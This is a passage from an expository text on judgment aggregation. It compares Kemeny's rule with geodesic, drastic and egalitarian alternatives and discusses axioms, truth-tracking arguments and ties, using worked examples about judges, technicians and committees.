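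They also give a profile of seven people on which the two distances lead to different outcomes. On p, q and p∧q, two people answer (yes, yes, yes), two answer (yes, no, no) and three answer (no, yes, no).

| Judgment set (p, q, p∧q) | Total Hamming distance | Total geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|
| (yes, yes, yes) | 10 | 5 |
| (yes, no, no) | 10 | 8 |
| (no, yes, no) | 8 | 6 |
| (no, no, no) | 11 | 9 |

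A group of seven people accepts p by 4 to 3 and q by 5 to 2, but rejects p∧q by 5 to 2. Kemeny's rule rejects p, overruling the narrow majority, while the geodesic rule accepts p∧q despite the larger majority against it.

### Is it really double counting?

Supporters of the Hamming distance can reply that Kemeny's rule does use logical links when it rules out inconsistent sets. This is how votes on p∧q affect the group's answers on p and q. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes the rule as based on the idea that correlations between propositions "should be exploited rather than neglected".

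Whether the distance should take account of the links a second time depends on what it is meant to measure. Nehring and Pivato distinguish between seeking a compromise, which accommodates the members' views as well as possible, and seeking the conclusion that an impartial observer would find best supported. For a compromise, they treat the Hamming distance as each person's "burden of compromise". A judge who is outvoted on whether there was a breach, and consequently on whether the defendant is liable, must accept two unwelcome findings, and it seems fair to count both. The objection is much stronger when the aim is to find the best-supported conclusion, because an observer who already knows someone's answers on p and q gains no further evidence from that person's answer on p∧q.

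The geodesic distance also has problems, since it can let a group accept a proposition that everyone rejects. Suppose that two people vote on p, q and p∧q, and answer (yes, no, no) and (no, yes, no), so both reject the conjunction. Their sets are two links apart, and (yes, yes, yes) and (no, no, no) are each one link from both. Every consistent set therefore has a total geodesic distance of 2, and the rule allows (yes, yes, yes) as an outcome. Under the Hamming distance, (yes, yes, yes) has a total of 4 and the other three sets have 2, so Kemeny's rule rejects the conjunction in every outcome. (On larger agendas Kemeny's rule can also overrule a unanimous group, but only if every alternative would overrule majorities whose margins add up to at least as much.) Duddy and Piggins acknowledge in a footnote that, by their measure, a set can lie on a shortest path between two others without being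 a compromise between them.

Geodesic distances can also change when the group rules out a set that nobody holds. If the climate panel adopts the constraint q→p, which excludes (no, yes, yes), no set lies between those of judges 1 and 3 any more. All three judges are then at distance 1 from one another, and the single outcome becomes a three-way tie. Hamming distances between the remaining sets stay the same.

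For some problems, the choice of distance makes no difference. In the technicians' case, declaring another component faulty never breaks the constraint, so one diagnosis can be turned into any other by changing one disputed component at a time, first declaring components faulty and then declaring others sound. The two distances therefore agree for every pair of diagnoses, and Endriss and colleagues report the same outcome, with a total of 19, under both. Duddy and Piggins show that the distances also agree for strict rankings. They differ once rankings can contain ties, because the agenda then needs two issues for each pair, "x is above y" and "y is above x". The Hamming distance between x > y > z and its reverse is then 6, while the geodesic distance is 4.

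Slavkovik and Ågotnes propose a different way to avoid double counting. They take the answers a person would have to adopt to reach the group's set and count the fewest that logically imply the rest. Moving from (no, no, no) to (yes, yes, yes) on p, q and p∧q counts as 1, because accepting the conjunction implies the other two answers. Moving back counts as 2, because rejecting p does not settle q. Since the measure depends on direction, it is not strictly a distance, but a rule can still minimise its total.

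### Rewording the questions

Even with duplicates removed, the outcome can still depend on how the questions are worded. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, adapt an example from the German parliament's 1991 debate on whether it and the government should move from Bonn to Berlin. In their version, a committee of three must decide. Member 1 wants both institutions to move, member 2 only the parliament, and member 3 only the government.

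The committee could vote on whether the parliament should move, whether the government should move, and whether both should. Another motion proposed that the two institutions should be in the same city. The committee could vote on that in place of either the parliament question or the government question, because the answers to any two of these three questions settle the third. Cariani and colleagues use the example to show that premise-based voting depends on which two questions are chosen as premises. The table shows the results of applying distance-based rules to the same three opinions.

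| Issues, in addition to "both should move" | Hamming distance | Geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|
| parliament moves; government moves | three-way tie between the members' views | both move |
| parliament moves; same city | only the parliament moves | only the parliament moves |
| government moves; same city | only the government moves | only the government moves |

With the first agenda, the majority set is inconsistent because two members want the parliament to move, two want the government to move, and two oppose moving both. With either of the other agendas, the majority set is consistent, so Kemeny's rule adopts it. The members hold the same views in all three cases, and no agenda contains a duplicate issue.

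Cariani and colleagues prove that the only distances unaffected by every rewording of this sort are the drastic distance, which is 0 between identical judgment sets and 1 between any two that differ, and fixed multiples of it. A set's total drastic distance is the number of people who hold a different set, so minimising it means choosing the most common set. Dietrich and List call this the global plurality rule. The rule produces a three-way tie however the committee words its questions.

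The drawback is that a near match counts for no more than total disagreement, as in a vote between the technicians' whole diagnoses. On a long agenda, there may be no two people who agree on every issue, and then everyone's set is an outcome. Cariani and colleagues concede that plurality rules may seem implausible because they ignore similarities between sets, and suggest applying them to smaller groups of related propositions.

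The source of the agenda affects how worrying this dependence on wording is. Legal doctrine may tell a court which questions to ask. The technicians' questions each concern a separate part of a machine, so they have a reason to ask each one. The parliament committee has no such guide. If its members know one another's views, they may have more influence by arguing about the wording than by voting.

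### The total and the worst-off person

Rules can also differ in how they combine the distances to each person. Kemeny's rule minimises their sum, while the MaxHamming rule minimises the largest Hamming distance to any one person. A possible middle course is to minimise the sum of the squared distances, so that overruling someone on three issues counts nine times as much as overruling someone on one. The next table applies all three methods to some of the technicians' thirteen admissible diagnoses.

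| Faulty components | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 49 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 20 | 46 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 20 | 58 | 3 |
| 1 | 21 | 57 | 3 |
| all four | 28 | 74 | 3 |

Summing squared distances replaces Kemeny's outcome with the diagnosis that only technician 4 gave, because it differs from each of the large group of technicians 8–11 on at most two components. The MaxHamming rule returns nine diagnoses, including all five in the table. No admissible diagnosis is within distance 2 of every technician, so the rule excludes only the four that contradict some technician on every component. The nine include the diagnosis that everything is broken, which has the largest total distance of all thirteen admissible diagnoses.

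The MaxHamming rule is so indecisive here partly because it ignores how many people hold each view. Technician 4 has as much influence as technicians 8–11 together. This is hard to defend for a question of fact, because a single careless technician could rule out a diagnosis that ten others support.

The argument for the maximum is better when the members have to live with the result. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (Botan, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a student union buying paintings for its office. If most members love pop art, a rule that follows the majority may leave the others in a room they detest, when a different selection would have left nobody very unhappy. The paper defines two egalitarian requirements. The maximin property excludes an outcome if every member would be closer to some other admissible set than the worst-off member is to that outcome. The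 equity property requires the gap between the largest and smallest distances to be as small as possible. The MaxHamming rule satisfies the first, and the paper introduces a rule, MaxEq, that satisfies the second.

They use an example with two people, six issues and four admissible judgment sets to show that no rule can satisfy both. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Person 1 holds the first set and person 2 the second.

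| Judgment set | Distance to person 1 | Distance to person 2 | Sum | Largest distance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110000 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 001100 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 010000 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 111111 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Kemeny's rule returns the first three sets, since the sum is the same however the four disagreements are split between the two people. MaxHamming returns only 010000, which seems the natural compromise. MaxEq returns 111111, which overrules each person on four of the six issues. This leaves them equally dissatisfied, but neither is better off than under 010000. Botan and colleagues think such a rule could suit a kindergarten teacher choosing toys who mainly wants to prevent envy.

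If a third person joins and agrees with person 1, the sums become 4, 8, 5 and 12, and Kemeny's rule selects 110000, the majority's view. The largest distances and the gaps stay the same however many more people side with person 1, so the egalitarian rules give the same answers as before. As Botan and colleagues note, no rule with either egalitarian property can always follow a consistent majority. A group that wants to do so must therefore reject both properties. The axioms that support adding up the distances start from this preference for majorities.

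### The distance as a measure of what people want

These egalitarian rules use the Hamming distance to represent how dissatisfied a person is with an outcome, whereas Kemeny's rule uses it as part of a procedure for combining answers. Botan and colleagues assume that a person prefers whichever of two outcomes is closer to their own judgment set, and say that this is the most common way to model preferences in judgment aggregation. The assumption can be false even if the group has good reasons to use the unweighted distance in its rule.

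Judge 2, for instance, holds (yes, no, no), which is at distance 2 from each of the other judges' sets. If the unweighted distance represents judge 2's preferences, the judge is indifferent between those two sets. But if judge 2 cares twice as much about p as about either of the other issues, judge 1's set, which accepts p, is still at distance 2, while judge 3's is at distance 3, so judge 2 prefers judge 1's. Kemeny's rule does not take these weights into account and still returns all three sets. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) derives voters' preferences from a weighted Hamming distance in this way.

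The total distance therefore represents the group's total dissatisfaction only if everyone cares equally about every issue. If we weight the three issues 2, 1 and 1 for judge 2 and equally at 1 for the other judges, the totals for the three judges' sets are 4, 4 and 5, and judge 3's set is no longer among the best. One could object that judge 2's weights add up to 4 while each of the others' add up to 3. Scaling judge 2's weights down to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 changes the totals to 3.5, 4 and 4.25, which makes judge 1's set the only best one. To account for how much people care, a group would thus have to learn each person's weights and agree on a common scale for them.

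Kemeny's rule avoids both tasks because it uses only yes-or-no answers. People's own weights still matter when they consider misreporting, because two people with the same judgments may disagree about whether a false report would improve the outcome.

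## Arguments for the rule: axioms and finding the truth

There are two main arguments for Kemeny's rule. The first is that it is the only rule that satisfies all of a set of principles about how a group should treat its majorities. The second is that, if we treat people's answers as evidence and their errors follow a certain pattern, the rule's outcomes are the judgment sets most likely to be true.

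### Following more and larger majorities

Nehring and Pivato proved the main result of the first kind in their 2018 working paper, which a journal published in 2022. The result builds on a comparison they call supermajority efficiency, which counts how many majorities of at least a given size a judgment set follows. If one consistent set has at least as high a count as another for every size, and a higher count for at least one size, the group must not adopt the other.

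*Majority rule in the absence of a majority* (Nehring and Pivato, 2013) gives an example in which 40% of a group hold the ranking a > b > c, 35% hold b > c > a and 25% hold c > a > b. A majority of 75% puts b above c, 65% put a above b, and 60% put c above a, so the majorities form a cycle. The ranking a > b > c follows the majorities of 75% and 65%, while b > c > a follows those of 75% and 60%. Both follow one majority of at least 75%, but a > b > c follows two of at least 65% and b > c > a only one. The same kind of comparison favours a > b > c over every other ranking.

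The comparison also settles the technicians' case. Their outcome, (yes, yes, no, yes), follows majorities of 8, 7 and 6. The popular diagnosis, (yes, no, yes, no), follows only those of 8 and 7, and (no, yes, yes, yes) follows those of 7, 7 and 6. It does not settle the earlier variant in which technician 4 joins technicians 8–11, where the yes votes are 8, 6, 8 and 6. Declaring component 1 faulty follows majorities of 8, 6 and 6, while declaring components 2 and 4 faulty follows two majorities of 8. The first diagnosis follows one more majority but one fewer of size 8, so supermajority efficiency allows both.

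### The three axioms

Ensemble Supermajority Efficiency applies the same comparison to several decisions at once, provided they share the same issues and constraint. Suppose the technicians cast 8, 6, 8 and 6 yes votes for machine A, and 7, 6, 7 and 6 for machine B. A rule might declare component 1 faulty on A, and components 2 and 4 faulty on B. Each diagnosis is efficient on its own, but together they overrule a majority of 8 on A and two majorities of 6 on B. Swapping the diagnoses would overrule majorities of only 7, 6 and 6. The axiom therefore excludes rules that weigh large majorities against small ones inconsistently across decisions.

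Under continuity, if a judgment set is an outcome for every profile in a sequence that approaches some limit, it is also an outcome for the limit profile. This rules out breaking ties by a fixed order. Suppose a group contains a thousand copies of each of the three climate judges, plus one person who agrees with judge 2. Kemeny's rule returns only judge 2's set. As the number of copies grows, the additional person's share of the group shrinks towards zero, so judge 2's set must still be an outcome when the three camps are equal. A rule that broke this tie by choosing only judge 1's set would therefore violate the axiom.

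Reinforcement requires that if two separate groups have at least one outcome in common, the outcomes for the merged group are exactly the ones they share. Kemeny's rule satisfies this because the merged group's total distance is the sum of the two groups' totals. A set that minimises the total in both groups therefore minimises the combined total, and any other set has a larger one.

The axiom is most useful for a rule that can return several outcomes. For the three judges, the rule returns three tied outcomes. For a second panel of two members, one who agrees with judge 1 and one who agrees with judge 2, it returns those two members' sets.

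| Judgment set (p, q, p→q) | Total for the three judges | Total for the second panel | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| (yes, yes, yes) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (yes, no, no) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| (no, no, yes) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (no, yes, yes) | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The merged panel keeps the two shared outcomes and drops judge 3's set. If each panel had announced only one outcome, the first might have picked judge 3's set and the second judge 1's. They would have seemed to disagree, and Reinforcement would not have applied to the merged panel.

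Nehring and Pivato proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies all three axioms if the agenda is "thick", meaning that no single linear equation connects the majority margins in every possible profile. An agenda that contains the same question twice is not thick, because the two margins are always equal. The climate panel's original agenda is thick, but it would not be if everyone also had to accept q→p. The theorem still applies if only the group's answers have to satisfy q→p, because thickness depends only on the judgment sets that individuals may hold.

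All three axioms are necessary. Choosing the most common judgment set satisfies Reinforcement and Continuity, but in the technicians' case it selects the popular diagnosis, which is not supermajority efficient. Kemeny's rule with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies everything except Continuity. The rules that fail only Reinforcement are close relatives of Kemeny's rule.

### Why the cost of overruling a majority has to be linear

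Any rule that satisfies Ensemble Supermajority Efficiency and Continuity is what Nehring and Pivato call an additive majority rule. Such a rule assigns a penalty for overruling each majority, which increases with the majority's margin as a share of the group, and picks the consistent sets with the lowest total penalty. In some cases the penalties have to include infinitely large or small numbers. Under Kemeny's rule the penalty is proportional to the margin. Another rule might use the square of the margin, to make large majorities especially hard to overrule.

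On the climate panel's agenda all these rules agree, because they always remove a contradiction by overruling the smallest majority. Under the technicians' constraint, they can give different outcomes. Suppose a second group of eleven technicians gives the same answers as the original eleven, but with components 2 and 4 swapped.

| | First eleven | Second eleven | All twenty-two |
|---|---|---|---|
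| Margins on components 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 3, 3, 1 | 5, 1, 3, 3 | 10, 4, 6, 4 |
| Squared cost of declaring 3 faulty | 9 | 9 | 36 |
| Squared cost of declaring 2 and 4 faulty | 9 + 1 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 | 16 + 16 = 32 |
| Kemeny cost of declaring 3 faulty | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Kemeny cost of declaring 2 and 4 faulty | 4 | 4 | 8 |

With squared margins, each group concludes that only component 3 is faulty, but together they conclude that component 3 works and components 2 and 4 are faulty. Under Kemeny's rule, the groups conclude that component 3 is faulty both separately and together.

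The two diagnoses tie under the squared rule when the squared margin on component 3 equals the sum of the squared margins on components 2 and 4. This equation describes a curved surface, so the average of two profiles on one side can lie on the other. Reinforcement requires the boundary between two outcomes to be flat. Nehring and Pivato's proof uses this flatness to show that a small gain in support must be worth the same however large the majority already is. An earlier version of the theorem, in Nehring and Pivato's (2011) slides also titled *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, needed an extra condition on the cost function, which they conjectured was unnecessary.

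### Weights, and the older theorem for rankings

When issues carry different weights, thickness is no longer enough. Nehring and Pivato prove a weighted version of the theorem under either of two stronger conditions:

- Every pattern of majorities can occur, and some inconsistent set has nearest consistent approximations at unequal distances from it. An approximation counts as nearest here if no other consistent set lies between it and the inconsistent set.
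- The agenda is thick, and two consistent sets differ on at least three issues with no other consistent set between them.

The technicians' agenda meets the first condition. The inconsistent verdict that everything works is one change away from declaring component 3 faulty and two changes away from declaring components 2 and 4 faulty.

Choosing a committee of limited size can fail both conditions. Suppose 21 people may each name at most two of three candidates, and Ann gets 12 votes, Bea 14 and Cat 16. All three have majorities, with margins of 3, 7 and 11, but only two can serve. Let the weights be 4 for Ann, 1 for Bea and 4 for Cat. The weighted Kemeny rule drops Bea, because the penalty for overruling a majority is 4 × 3 = 12 for Ann and only 1 × 7 = 7 for Bea. A rule that squares the margins drops Ann instead, because the penalties become 4 × 9 = 36 and 1 × 49 = 49. This squared rule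 still satisfies Reinforcement here, because for this kind of problem it is equivalent to the linear rule with weights 2, 1 and 2. Satisfying the axioms therefore doesn't show whether a rule uses a different penalty function or different weights.

Young and Levenglick proved the corresponding theorem for rankings in 1978. Kemeny's rule is the only ranking rule that satisfies Reinforcement, treats all alternatives alike (neutrality), and follows the majorities whenever they form a ranking (Condorcet consistency). Their assumptions are weaker on the whole than Nehring and Pivato's, so the newer theorem does not improve on theirs for rankings, but it also covers other agendas.

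For rankings, neutrality rules out unequal weights because relabelling the alternatives can turn any pairwise comparison into any other. Most agendas have much less symmetry. The technicians could give components 1 and 3 double weight and still treat 1 like 3 and 2 like 4. This weighted rule follows consistent majorities and satisfies Reinforcement, but it identifies components 2 and 4 as faulty, with a penalty of 4, rather than component 3, with a penalty of 6. Unweighted supermajority efficiency excludes the weighted rule, but only by assuming that all issues count equally.

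### How convincing are the axioms?

Reinforcement is easiest to defend if the group wants a compromise. If one judgment set requires the least compromise from each of two groups, it also requires the least from the two combined. Nehring and Pivato admit that the case is weaker if the group wants the conclusion that the evidence best supports. If one group is unanimous on an issue and another is almost evenly split, the merged group has a clear majority but no unanimity, which may be a different kind of evidence from what either group had. They therefore offer a substitute, Judgement Consistency, which roughly requires that a given change of opinion among some members shift the balance between two judgment sets in the same way whatever the other members think. Together with Continuity, it implies Reinforcement. But someone who thinks that the last dissenter from an otherwise unanimous view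 deserves special attention would reject it too.

A group that cares about its worst-off members would instead object to the focus on majorities. Baanders (2023), in *Nash Social Welfare in Judgement Aggregation*, introduced the Kemeny–Nash rule, hoping for outcomes that are both efficient and fair. In welfare economics, Nash welfare is the product of people's welfare levels rather than their sum, so it falls sharply if anyone does very badly.

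One method scores each possible outcome by counting the issues on which each person agrees with it and multiplying these counts. In the earlier six-issue example, two people hold 110000 and one holds 001100. The majority's set scores 6 × 6 × 2 = 72, while the compromise 010000 scores 5 × 5 × 3 = 75. The compromise scores higher even though the majority's set is consistent, so this method is not supermajority efficient.

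### The most likely truth

For the second argument, suppose that exactly one consistent judgment set T is true. Each person answers each issue correctly with the same probability r, which is greater than ½, and all errors are independent, both between people and between issues. If the total distance of T is D, the profile contains D wrong answers and nm − D right ones, so

probability of the profile if T is true = rⁿᵐ⁻ᴰ × (1 − r)ᴰ = rⁿᵐ × ((1 − r)/r)ᴰ.

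Since (1 − r)/r is less than 1, this probability is highest when D is smallest. Kemeny's outcomes are therefore the maximum-likelihood estimates, the possible truths that make the observed answers most probable. If every consistent set was equally probable beforehand, they are also the most probable truths. We don't need to know r, only that it is above ½. With a single issue, this is the standard argument for majority voting, which *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) sets out for a choice between two alternatives.

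The model also gives a reason to accept Reinforcement when the aim is to find the truth. Each additional vote multiplies the relative likelihoods by the same factor, however large the majority already is, as long as the errors are independent.

### When the issues are linked

Judges' errors on logically linked issues can't be fully independent if every judge is consistent. If the true answers are (yes, yes, yes) and a judge errs only on q, the judge's answers are (yes, no, yes), which is contradictory.

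One way to repair the model is to suppose that people who contradict themselves start again until their answers are consistent. For rankings, this doesn't change the maximum-likelihood result. *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery* (2019) notes that Kemeny's rule gives the maximum-likelihood ranking both when errors on pairs are independent and in the Mallows model, which allows only consistent rankings.

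On the climate panel's agenda it makes a difference, because some truths have more consistent sets close to them than others. Let r = 2/3, so that each additional error halves the probability of a consistent set. If (yes, yes, yes) is true, the other consistent sets are at distances 1, 2 and 2, and a judge gets everything right with probability 1/(1 + ½ + ¼ + ¼) = 50%. The probability is the same if (no, no, yes) is true. If (yes, no, no) is true, the distances are 2, 2 and 3, and the probability rises to about 62%. The three judges' sets have equal total distances, but the profile is almost 1.9 times as probable if judge 2's set is true as it is if either of the others is.

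Alternatively, the judges might form independent views on p and q and then work out p→q. Only the votes on p and q would then count as evidence, and judge 2's set would again be the most likely truth, twice as likely as either of the others. The three-way tie therefore depends on an error model that the judges can't satisfy.

Independence between people is also doubtful. Dietrich and List point out that group members often talk to one another and share evidence, which may mislead them all. If ten climate experts rely on the same flawed model, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the formula implies. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer 2012) shows, however, that if votes may depend on one another in any way, every voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimate under some model of errors. Dropping independence altogether would therefore leave the argument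 with no reason to favour Kemeny's rule over any other.

### Do groups reach the right conclusion?

Dietrich and List show that if people are independent and each is more likely right than wrong on every issue, the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right on every issue. The majority set is then consistent, because the truth is, so Kemeny's rule returns it and the links between issues need not affect the result. Dietrich and List consider these assumptions very unrealistic. If people only tend to be competent, and sometimes face misleading evidence, larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability usually levels off below 100%.

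Competence on every issue is especially hard to achieve when one issue depends on several others. Someone who is right 60% of the time on each of two independent premises will accept both, when both are true, only 36% of the time. Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger (2009), in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, studied how this affects different rules, using the example of a city council that may build a harbour if and only if there is enough demand and the harbour would not badly affect a marine reserve. Each member judges the two premises independently, is right on each with probability r, and derives the conclusion from them. The rules differ in how much weight they give to votes on the conclusion. If the weight is zero, the council votes on the premises alone. If it equals the weight of each premise, the council uses Kemeny's rule, with ties counting against the harbour. If it is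 unlimited, the council votes on the conclusion alone.

Suppose both premises are true and the council is very large. A share r of the members accepts each premise, and a share r² accepts the conclusion. Kemeny's rule approves the harbour only if rejecting one premise and the conclusion would be worse, which requires (2r − 1) + (2r² − 1) > 0, or r > 0.618. The threshold is 0.5 for voting on the premises and 0.707 for voting on the conclusion. When the harbour should not be built, all three methods eventually get it right if r is above 0.5. If each premise is true with probability ½, the chance of reaching the right conclusion approaches these limits as the council grows:

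| Members' accuracy on each premise | Premises only | Kemeny's rule | Conclusion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.64 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 0.72 or 0.80 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A council that always refused to build would also be right 75% of the time, so a rule eventually does no better below its threshold than always refusing.

Hartmann and colleagues also calculated results for groups of up to about 40 people. Voting on the premises generally did best, except in small groups with low accuracy, where majorities formed by chance approved the harbour too often. For example, with three members who are each right 60% of the time, voting on the premises has a 71% chance of reaching the right conclusion in the model, compared with 73% for Kemeny's rule.

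Penalising mistaken approval more heavily than mistaken refusal did not change the ranking in a test with eleven members and an accuracy of 0.7. With seven members and correlated premises, voting on the premises again did best when accuracy was 2/3, but a weight close to that of Kemeny's rule did better when accuracy was 3/5.

These results support giving the conclusion less weight than Kemeny's rule does, but they partly follow from the design. Members make errors only on the premises, so their votes on the conclusion add no information. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead reason from the conclusion back to the premises. A council member who has seen similar projects succeed or fail might judge the harbour as a whole more reliably than either premise. Ignoring that member's vote on the conclusion would then discard the best evidence available.

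## Several optimal outcomes: when ties arise and what it costs to break them

A rule is resolute if it returns exactly one judgment set for every profile, and irresolute if it can return several. Kemeny's rule is irresolute. For the three judges, it returns all three of their own sets, each with a total distance of 4, compared with 5 for (no, yes, yes). The three outcomes don't all agree on any issue. If the panel has to publish one report, it needs something besides Kemeny's rule to decide whether to predict an ice-free Arctic Ocean.

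### When there is only one outcome

When the majority set is complete and consistent, it is the only outcome, because every other set goes against the majority on at least one issue. If some issues are evenly split but the majorities do not contradict each other, the outcomes are exactly the complete and consistent sets that contain every majority answer, since either answer to an evenly split issue adds the same distance. Ties can therefore arise only when an issue is evenly split or the majority set is inconsistent.

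*Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) gives the same condition for rankings, under the name "strict stochastic transitivity". It holds when the majorities form a ranking and no pair of options is evenly split. There is then a single outcome, which orders the options by how many rivals each one beats.

Neither an inconsistent majority nor an even split always leads to a tie. The technicians' majorities contradict each other, but there is only one cheapest way to repair them. Even splits can be harmless because the links between issues may settle them. An example from Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, has both harmless splits and harmful ones. Four voters rank eight options, numbered 1 to 8, as follows:

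- 3, 7, 1, 4, 2, 5, 8, 6
- 2, 5, 8, 1, 3, 4, 7, 6
- 3, 6, 8, 7, 4, 1, 2, 5
- 5, 2, 8, 3, 1, 7, 4, 6

Of the 28 pairs of options, ten are split two against two. The majorities on the other pairs are consistent. They put 2 above 5, 5 above 8, 8 and 3 each above both 1 and 7, 1 and 7 above 4, and 6 at the bottom. Transitivity then settles six of the ten split pairs. For instance, the voters are split on 2 and 1, but 2 must go above 1 because 2 is above 8 and 8 is above 1. The four pairs still open are 3 with each of 2, 5 and 8, and 1 with 7. Option 3 can go in any of four places around the sequence 2, 5, 8, and 1 and 7 can go in either order, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 outcomes, each with a total distance of 35.

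### How many outcomes there can be

If two people disagree on k issues that have no logical connection, either answer to a disputed issue contradicts exactly one of them. Every combination of answers to the disputed issues therefore adds k to the total distance, so 2ᵏ outcomes tie as optimal, which is 1,024 for ten disputed issues.

Logical links between issues reduce the number of tied outcomes. A panel of only judges 1 and 2 disagrees on two issues, q and p→q, but has two outcomes rather than four, because once the panel accepts p, it must accept both or neither. When two voters submit rankings, the outcomes are all the rankings that preserve the comparisons on which the voters agree, as *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) notes. If the voters rank ten options in opposite orders, they agree on no comparison, and all 3,628,800 rankings are outcomes.

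These examples depend on even splits, but ties can be just as much trouble for a group with an odd number of members. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, consider agendas that split into independent parts, where any consistent answers to one part are compatible with any consistent answers to the others. They prove that Kemeny's rule is "agenda separable", meaning that its outcomes for the whole agenda are all the combinations of one outcome from each part. This holds because the total distance is the sum of the distances on the parts, so a group can minimise each separately.

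Suppose the three judges answer a version of p, q and p→q for each of k unrelated regions, and disagree in the same pattern every time. Each region has three outcomes, so the whole agenda has 3ᵏ. With ten regions, there are 30 issues and 59,049 outcomes. Only three of these outcomes match one judge's complete judgment set, and the rest combine different judges' answers for different regions.

Computational experiments on rankings have also found large numbers of optimal outcomes. In *How to transform all multiple solutions of the Kemeny Ranking Problem*, Muravyov, Baranov and Emelyanova (2019) cite Muravyov's earlier finding that four voters and fifteen options can produce more than ten million optimal rankings, some very different from one another.

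### Ties that symmetry makes unavoidable

For some profiles, every rule produces a tie unless it favours certain people or certain options. One example is the Condorcet cycle, in which three voters submit a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Renaming a as b, b as c, and c as a turns a > b > c into b > c > a, b > c > a into c > a > b, and c > a > b into a > b > c. The group still submits the same three rankings, but each is now held by a different voter.

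A rule that treats people alike must return the same result for both profiles. If it also treats options alike, the second result must be the first with the names changed, so the result must stay the same under the renaming. No single ranking does, because the renaming puts a different option on top, so such a rule cannot return a single ranking here. Repeating the renaming takes any ranking through three different ones, so the rule must return the voters' three rankings, the other three, or all six. Kemeny's rule returns the voters' three.

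*Breaking ties in collective decision making* (2017) shows that, for rankings, a resolute rule that treats all people alike and all options alike exists if and only if no whole number from 2 up to the number of options divides the number of people. With three options, groups of 5, 7 or 11 people meet this condition, but groups of 3, 4, 6 or 9 do not. With ten options, the smallest group of more than one person that meets it has eleven members.

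Choosing one winner is slightly easier than choosing a ranking. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) cites a result by Moulin that a rule can treat all people alike and all options alike, and always choose a single winner, unless the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of people, each greater than 1. Such a rule therefore exists for two voters and three options, but it sometimes has to elect an option that both voters rank last. If they submit a > b > c and b > a > c, swapping a and b gives the same two rankings, so the rule cannot choose either of them and must elect c.

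Symmetry also matters for judgments, provided that we rename issues only in ways that preserve the links between them. Costantini, Groenland and Endriss (2016), in *Judgment Aggregation under Issue Dependencies*, show why. A common version of neutrality requires that if every person gives the same answer to two issues, the group does too. They construct a profile of six people on which Kemeny's rule accepts one such issue and rejects the other, because the majorities on the remaining issues leave only one admissible set. They see this as a flaw in the axiom, which ignores asymmetries in the constraint.

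The links on the climate panel's agenda allow one renaming, in which p trades places with ¬q and q with ¬p, because p→q is equivalent to ¬q→¬p. This swaps the sets of judges 1 and 3 and leaves judge 2's unchanged. A rule that respects the symmetry therefore can't single out judge 1's set or judge 3's, but it can single out judge 2's, as the geodesic rule does. The three-way tie under Kemeny's rule here results from using the Hamming distance. If the panel adopts the constraint q→p, however, every admissible set accepts exactly two of the propositions p, ¬q and p→q, and these three become interchangeable. The argument about the Condorcet cycle then applies, and every rule that treats all judges alike and all propositions alike must return all three sets.

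### What "generically unique" means

Nehring and Pivato write that the judgment set with the most agreement is "generically" unique. They describe a profile by the share of the group behind each judgment set, and allow these shares to be any numbers that add up to 1. Two judgment sets tie only if the shares satisfy a particular linear equation. This equation fails for some profiles, because a group that unanimously holds one of the two sets has that set as its only outcome. The profiles where the two sets tie therefore have zero volume in the space of all profiles, just as a line has zero area in a plane. Since there are only finitely many pairs of sets, the profiles with any tie also have zero volume.

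For example, suppose that everyone in a group holds one of the three judges' sets. Any two of these sets are at distance 2, so a set's total distance from the group is twice the number of people who hold a different set, and in an odd group the most common set wins. The shares of the group holding each set add up to 1, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Ties for the most common set lie on three line segments that meet at the centre, where each share is one third. A point chosen at random would almost certainly lie on none of these segments.

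In a committee of n people, however, every share is a multiple of 1/n, so the profile can only be one of a limited number of points. When n is small, many of these points lie exactly on the segments, and the three judges' profile is at the centre. A result that holds "generically" is therefore a good guide for an electorate, or for a group whose members have finely graded voting weights, but it is little use to a panel of three.

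### The Condorcet set, where several answers are normal

Even in large groups, near-uniqueness depends on using the size of the majorities. The Condorcet set, which is defined without regard to their size, contains every consistent judgment set that cannot follow another majority without giving up one it already follows. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic call the rule that returns all of these judgment sets the maximum Condorcet rule. If no issue is evenly split, every Kemeny outcome belongs to the Condorcet set, because following another majority without giving up any would reduce the total distance.

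For the technicians, the Condorcet set contains three diagnoses: component 1 is faulty, component 3 is faulty, or components 2 and 4 are both faulty. Kemeny's rule picks component 3 because that diagnosis overrules a margin of only 3. For the three judges, the Condorcet set and Kemeny's outcomes are the same.

The Condorcet set and Kemeny's rule differ more than these small cases suggest. Suppose twenty voters are divided eight, seven and five between a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, the same proportions as in Nehring and Pivato's example. The majorities form a cycle, so the Condorcet set contains all three rankings, while Kemeny's rule returns only a > b > c. The Condorcet set stays the same if the proportions change slightly, so its multiple outcomes do not depend on a numerical coincidence. If the same voters face k unrelated decisions of this kind, the Condorcet set has 3ᵏ members,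 while Kemeny's rule still returns one outcome.

### How often ties occur

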